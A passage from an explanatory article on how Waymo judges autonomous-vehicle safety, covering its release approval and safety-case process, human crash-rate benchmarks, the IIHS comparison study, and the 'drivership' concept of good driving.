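| Behavioural | Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Behavioural | High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones come to light |

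The four criteria that cover all three groups of hazards mainly concern whether staff have carried out safety processes properly, while most of the behavioural criteria concern how the AV drives.

Predicted collision risk is the closest to an ordinary crash rate. Because real crashes are scarce, Waymo adds simulations of how recorded events could have ended differently, for example if a safety driver had not taken over. Errors in the simulation carry over into the predicted rate.

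The impeded-progress criterion addresses AVs' tendency to stop when confused, a problem Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar had raised in 2020. An AV could avoid many collisions by stopping whenever it was uncertain, but it would block traffic and create new dangers behind it.

Reviewers weigh the twelve results by judgement, because Favarò and colleagues considered it impossible at present to combine such different risks into one number. A single event can still block a release or restrict a service already on the road, and both have happened at Waymo. Judgement lets reviewers give less weight to poor data, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to tell how bad a result must be to stop a launch.

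### Who approves a release?

Three levels of staff take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision and approves the targets, which the company sets before each evaluation.

The board can attach conditions to its approval. It can exclude difficult weather such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, limit the fleet's total mileage, or divide the permitted miles unevenly between cities.

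A mileage limit reduces the harm from a mistaken prediction by controlling exposure, the quantity missing from Fraade-Blanar's studies of older drivers. If Waymo predicts one serious crash per 10 million miles and permits 2 million miles, it should expect 0.2 serious crashes. If the true rate is five times higher, the expected number is still only one.

In 2017, Fraade-Blanar and Kalra proposed that a federal agency set fleet caps and decide when to raise them. In Waymo's process, the company makes both decisions.

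### The risk of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a system-safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues cited her 2020 white paper on the limits of safety assurance and acknowledged the concern that developers may assemble a safety case after finishing the design and include only favourable results. Leveson also criticised Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing safety arguments as a tree of claims, because it can encourage this bias. The Waymo team accepted that its own format might have the same weakness.

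In response, the team wrote its arguments in tables instead of trees. The tables have a column for limitations and another for counter-arguments, where authors must describe alternatives and explain why they rejected them. The safety case also covers development practices, so it starts before the vehicle is finished. Certified safety experts who had not developed or run the test methods led the writing. The owners of the methods and other specialists then checked the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer checked it for bias.

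These measures should catch some errors, especially where the owner of a method has overlooked its weaknesses. But the writers and reviewers all worked for the company that wanted to launch the vehicles. The team also built its arguments from methods that Waymo already used. This helps the safety case reflect actual practice, but it could lead the team to defend methods they should question.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that manufacturers need a convincing safety argument both before and after release, and that liability cases can bring renewed scrutiny of that argument. But a court case after a crash comes too late to prevent harm to the people involved.

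The published papers do not allow a full outside review. Favarò and colleagues described theirs as "a methods paper, not a results paper", and the evidence column in their template links to internal documents. They also warned that the quality of an argument does not imply the quality of the automated system. The 2025 paper adds the approval criteria but leaves out the numerical targets, although other Waymo papers explain how the company sets some of them. Readers can therefore assess much of the reasoning, but they cannot use these two papers to check whether a particular release met its targets or whether those targets were strict enough. According to the 2025 paper, industry and regulators would need to agree on which measures to use and then on minimum benchmarks.

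## How does her research at Waymo judge whether a vehicle drives well?

At Waymo, Fraade-Blanar has worked on two ways of judging an AV's driving. One is to compare how often AVs and people crash. The other is to assess whether a vehicle behaves as other road users think it should, even when nobody crashes.

### A benchmark for human drivers

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, calculated human crash rates for Maricopa (which includes Phoenix), San Francisco and Los Angeles, three counties where driverless taxis then operated. Fraade-Blanar was the third of six authors, all of whom worked at Waymo. The paper lists her contribution as drafting, reviewing and editing the text, while others handled the data and statistics.

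The team used public records from 2021, taking crash counts from police reports and mileage from separate government traffic estimates, and had to make both cover the same driving. Driverless taxis then carried the public only on surface streets, so the researchers removed motorways from both as far as the records allowed, along with heavy vehicles and motorcycles. Removing motorways made a large difference in San Francisco, where the police-reported crash rate was 34% higher on surface streets than on all roads.

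They also found a common counting error in earlier studies, which counted crashes for human drivers rather than crashed vehicles. Suppose six cars in a town each drive 2,000 miles. Two of them collide, and a third runs off the road. Over the 12,000 miles driven, that is one crash per 6,000 miles but one crashed car per 4,000 miles. AV companies count their own crashed vehicles, so the human figure should count vehicles too. Counting vehicles raises the national human rate by 78%, from 1.95 to 3.46 per million miles.

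Kalra and Paddock's 275-million-mile calculation used deaths per mile, which has a similar problem. Scanlon and colleagues put the national rate at 22.5 passenger vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles on surface streets, about twice the older figure of 10.9 deaths. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 133 million miles without a fatal crash when the new rate is used. Part of the difference between the two rates comes from using a later year and different roads.

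The mileage needed also depends heavily on how much safer the AV is. Kalra and Paddock had considered an AV with a fatality rate 20% below the human rate. Scanlon and colleagues estimated that an AV with half the human rate of fatal crashes would need about a billion miles to show a difference, and one with a tenth of the human rate would need 187 million. For crashes with injuries, the estimates are 12.9 million and 2.4 million miles.

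### Crashes that nobody reports

People often don't report crashes to the police, whereas AV companies had to report almost any contact that caused damage. The team used a federal estimate that police reports miss 32% of non-fatal injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage. They in effect divided the national injury rate of 1.22 per million miles by 0.68, the share of non-fatal injury crashes that people report, which raised the rate to about 1.8.

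A second estimate, from cars fitted with recording equipment, is that 84% of damage-only crashes go unreported, so the table's first row gives a range.

| Passenger vehicles in crashes, per million miles on surface streets | National | Maricopa | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage or injury, corrected | 9.44–21.0 | 9.97–22.3 | 10.5–17.9 | 7.53–15.3 |
| Police-reported | 4.31 | 4.55 | 5.77 | 3.71 |
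| Any injury, corrected | 1.78 | 1.88 | 5.55 | 2.41 |
| Fatal | 0.0225 | 0.0250 | 0.0332 | 0.0223 |

The paper's text gives 2.55 for injury crashes in Los Angeles, but its own counts produce the 2.41 shown here.

The figures for minor crashes are the least reliable. A separate study of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco recorded 64.9 crashes per million miles, several times the top of the range for that county. California also does not require police to report damage-only crashes to the state database, so its police-reported rates may be too low. Injury crashes are a better basis for comparison, although a national correction may not suit every city.

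Most of these adjustments raise the estimated human crash rate, which makes an AV look better by comparison. Each adjustment has good reasons behind it, but Waymo employees chose them, so outside researchers need to test the result by another method.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo now regularly publishes comparisons that build on these benchmarks. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most, because busy districts tend to have more crashes.

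| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The comparison includes crashes that other people caused. The percentages imply that Waymo vehicles had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58.

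The improvement varies by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. It would have had 169 front-to-rear injury crashes but had 88, almost half of all its injury crashes. An AV has less control over a crash when another car hits it from behind.

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. At the national surface-street rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, and a number that small can easily vary by chance. The published comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven much less.

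### An outside check from IIHS

IIHS, where Fraade-Blanar once held a research post, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor incidents from the AV total in *Rise of the machines*, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total.

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The three researchers reduced 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They then excluded some, such as those on private land, which left 736. They read the description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 (22%).

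Of these, 64 involved Waymo vehicles without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but it had only two crashes there. The San Francisco figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the human rate for the wider urban area, including Oakland, which was 2.40 crashes per million miles. Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself, where the 2023 benchmark was 5.77. Waymo's rate of 1.56 would be 73% lower than that.

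The researchers judged subjectively which crashes people would report, but they counted every "maybe" against the AVs. Their method also avoids the uncertain correction for unreported human crashes. The overall finding is more convincing because two methods with different weaknesses gave similar results. However, the studies are not completely independent, because IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage figures and two of its researchers had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff.

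### What the crash comparisons leave out

In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Companies must report crashes but not miles, so researchers can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough. The federal records also contain duplicates and descriptions with text removed. Teoh and colleagues recommended compulsory mileage reports by month and location, one clearly marked main record for each crash, and the injury scale police use.

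Journalists raised similar doubts. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, stressed that crash data for AVs are much harder to sort through than crash data for human drivers. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. So the results may not apply to rural roads, snow or other companies' vehicles.

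Empty vehicles also affect the injury figures. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo responds that its injury figures include people outside the vehicle and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes, so empty vehicles probably explain only a small part of the difference.

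Crash counts also miss bad driving that doesn't end in a collision, such as an AV blocking an ambulance. That trip adds miles to Waymo's record without adding a crash.

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Teoh and colleagues pointed out that a rate below this average does not make an AV "safe". Waymo also says that it uses its safety framework and safety case, not its crash record, to determine whether its vehicles are safe enough. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues urged researchers to consider what society expects of AVs as well as how AVs compare with current drivers.

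### Drivership and the death of Henry Bliss

Drivership means good driving, judged by how closely behaviour matches what society expects of road users. In a February 2025 paper, Fraade-Blanar, as first author, and her co-authors tried to define those expectations. Three of the co-authors worked at Waymo and three at universities.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues began with the first death in a US car crash. On 13 September 1899, Henry Bliss stepped off a streetcar in New York and turned to help his companion down. A truck parked on the right had forced a passing car close to the streetcar, and the car hit Bliss. He died the next day. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, but a court acquitted him because the crash was unintentional.

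The driver is hard to judge by the law, because New York had no traffic code until 1903 and there is no record that he was speeding. Bliss stepped into the car's path, but at a place where drivers could expect passengers to step out, so the driver could perhaps have slowed down.

To discuss such cases, the researchers distinguished three kinds of expectation. They took the first two from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and added the third. They did not apply these categories to the Bliss crash, so the examples in the last column are only illustrations.

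| Expectation | What it concerns | Possible example from 1899 |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | What drivers will do, judging by experience | Drivers squeeze past a stopped streetcar |
| Normative | What drivers ought to do | Drivers slow down in case passengers step out |
| Furtherance | What drivers could do to improve the road system | Drivers wait until every passenger is clear |

These expectations can overlap and change. A furtherance expectation can become normative if enough people come to see it as a duty, as US drivers now see stopping for school buses.

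Drivership judges driving against normative expectations, limited to what is physically and technically possible. In 2021, the average car needed 132 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, and a later record was 86 feet, so nobody can reasonably expect a car to stop from that speed in 75 feet. Likewise, if the driver in 1899 had been driving at a proper speed and his brakes could not have stopped the car in time, the collision alone would not show poor drivership.

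### Safety and courtesy

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also distinguished safety-centred behaviour, which directly affects the chance of injury, from socially aware behaviour, which concerns customs and courtesy and carries no clear or immediate risk. Safety takes priority, so a manoeuvre must be safe to count as good drivership but need not be courteous.

In the Bliss crash, the car's speed and its distance from the streetcar were matters of safety. Where the truck driver parked forced the car towards the streetcar, though it might seem merely inconsiderate. Unsafe and inconsiderate behaviour are therefore hard to tell apart when one person's discourtesy endangers someone else.

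Roadmanship covered only safe driving. Drivership adds courtesy and a reason for choosing one standard over another, namely that being common does not make a habit acceptable. Many people speed, for example, but the normative expectation is still that they drive at a safe speed.

The concept also helps explain "unreasonable risk" in a safety case. The researchers argued that the risk can be reasonable even when an AV is in a severe crash, if it responded properly to a danger that someone else created. Rude driving with no risk of injury may need correction without being a safety concern. This approach separates the quality of a decision from luck, but it also lets a company excuse a crash by judging its own vehicle's behaviour proper. Crash rates that include every collision, whoever caused it, are a useful check on those judgements.

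### Wargaming good driving

Fraade-Blanar also moderated an evening session on defining good driving at a TRB conference on 12 July 2023. The session used wargaming, in which participants take roles and work through a scenario. TRB listed other moderators including Blumenthal, her former RAND colleague, and staff from the research organisation Mitre, the AV developers Motional and Aurora, and Uber. The US and British transport departments were also involved.

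It was one of several such exercises. In 2022, she was a contact for TRB's *Adapting War Games to Explore Safety Measurement*, about leading measures. With Blumenthal and Julie Evans of Mitre, she also moderated TRB's *A Tale of Seven Cities* (2024), about introducing AVs in cities.

Although a wargame can show why a regulator and a developer disagree about the same manoeuvre, it cannot establish what the public expects, especially when the organisers come mainly from companies, research bodies and government.

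### Who decides what society expects?

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggested finding normative expectations in traffic laws, driver training, research, interviews and even casual conversation. They did not name anyone to decide what those expectations are. They limited drivership to stable norms that most people follow and that strongly affect behaviour.

Some driving behaviors have no settled norm. In one survey they cited, 19% of people thought hands-free phone calls while driving were dangerous, while 42% supported a ban. Norms also vary by place. A lane change that seems aggressive in one city may be normal and necessary in another. A popular norm may also be harmful. If insurers charge people more for braking hard, drivers may believe they should avoid it, even when it would prevent a crash.

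Another approach is to copy good local drivers. TRB's *Competent Driving Behavior* (2023) describes a proposal to measure roadmanship by local driving customs. Following those customs would help an AV fit in, but under the standard of drivership, the AV should not copy local drivers' bad habits.

The drivership researchers wanted developers, policymakers and the public to work towards agreement. Until they agree, the company that builds an AV has to turn broad expectations into exact requirements.

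### Can a model measure good driving?

Their main way of measuring driving was the behaviour reference model, a mathematical description of a driver or standard that a vehicle can be compared with. One example is NIEON, Waymo's model of a sober driver who is watching the danger. Its developers fitted it to recordings of real drivers in that state. It represents a normative expectation, or how people should drive, while a model that included drunk and distracted drivers would represent an empirical one, based on how people do drive.

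By this standard, Waymo's published crash comparisons use an empirical benchmark, since they include all human drivers. Waymo says a crash rate for unimpaired drivers would be valuable but hard to calculate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while impaired. It calls this unimpaired-driver benchmark a furtherance expectation, although the drivership paper treats sober driving as normative, and Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* puts it in both categories. Society already expects an AV to meet a normative standard, while a furtherance standard could be an optional improvement.

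NIEON tests only how a vehicle responds to danger, while another Waymo model, Surprise, helps judge whether the vehicle creates it. Surprise estimates what other road users expect the vehicle to do next, then measures either how far the vehicle's movement differs from those expectations or how much the road users must revise them. A sudden lane change would score higher than one the vehicle had clearly begun to prepare for.

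Surprise is an imperfect measure of drivership because people base their predictions on experience. Where drivers usually roll through stop signs, an AV that stops fully may surprise the driver behind, and the model would then penalise the AV for stopping correctly. Waymo therefore also needs to measure compliance with traffic laws, while allowing for cases where breaking a rule is safer.

Reference models can also misrepresent the drivers they are meant to describe. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cited a test in which other researchers compared two models from a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping with recordings of real drivers. One model generally reacted later than the drivers, and the other earlier.

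The team acknowledged that existing models cover narrow situations and are largely unconnected, and that assessing drivership may also require expert judgement. Their most developed examples concern collisions, surprising manoeuvres and traffic law. They offered no comparable model of courtesy, the main thing drivership adds to roadmanship.
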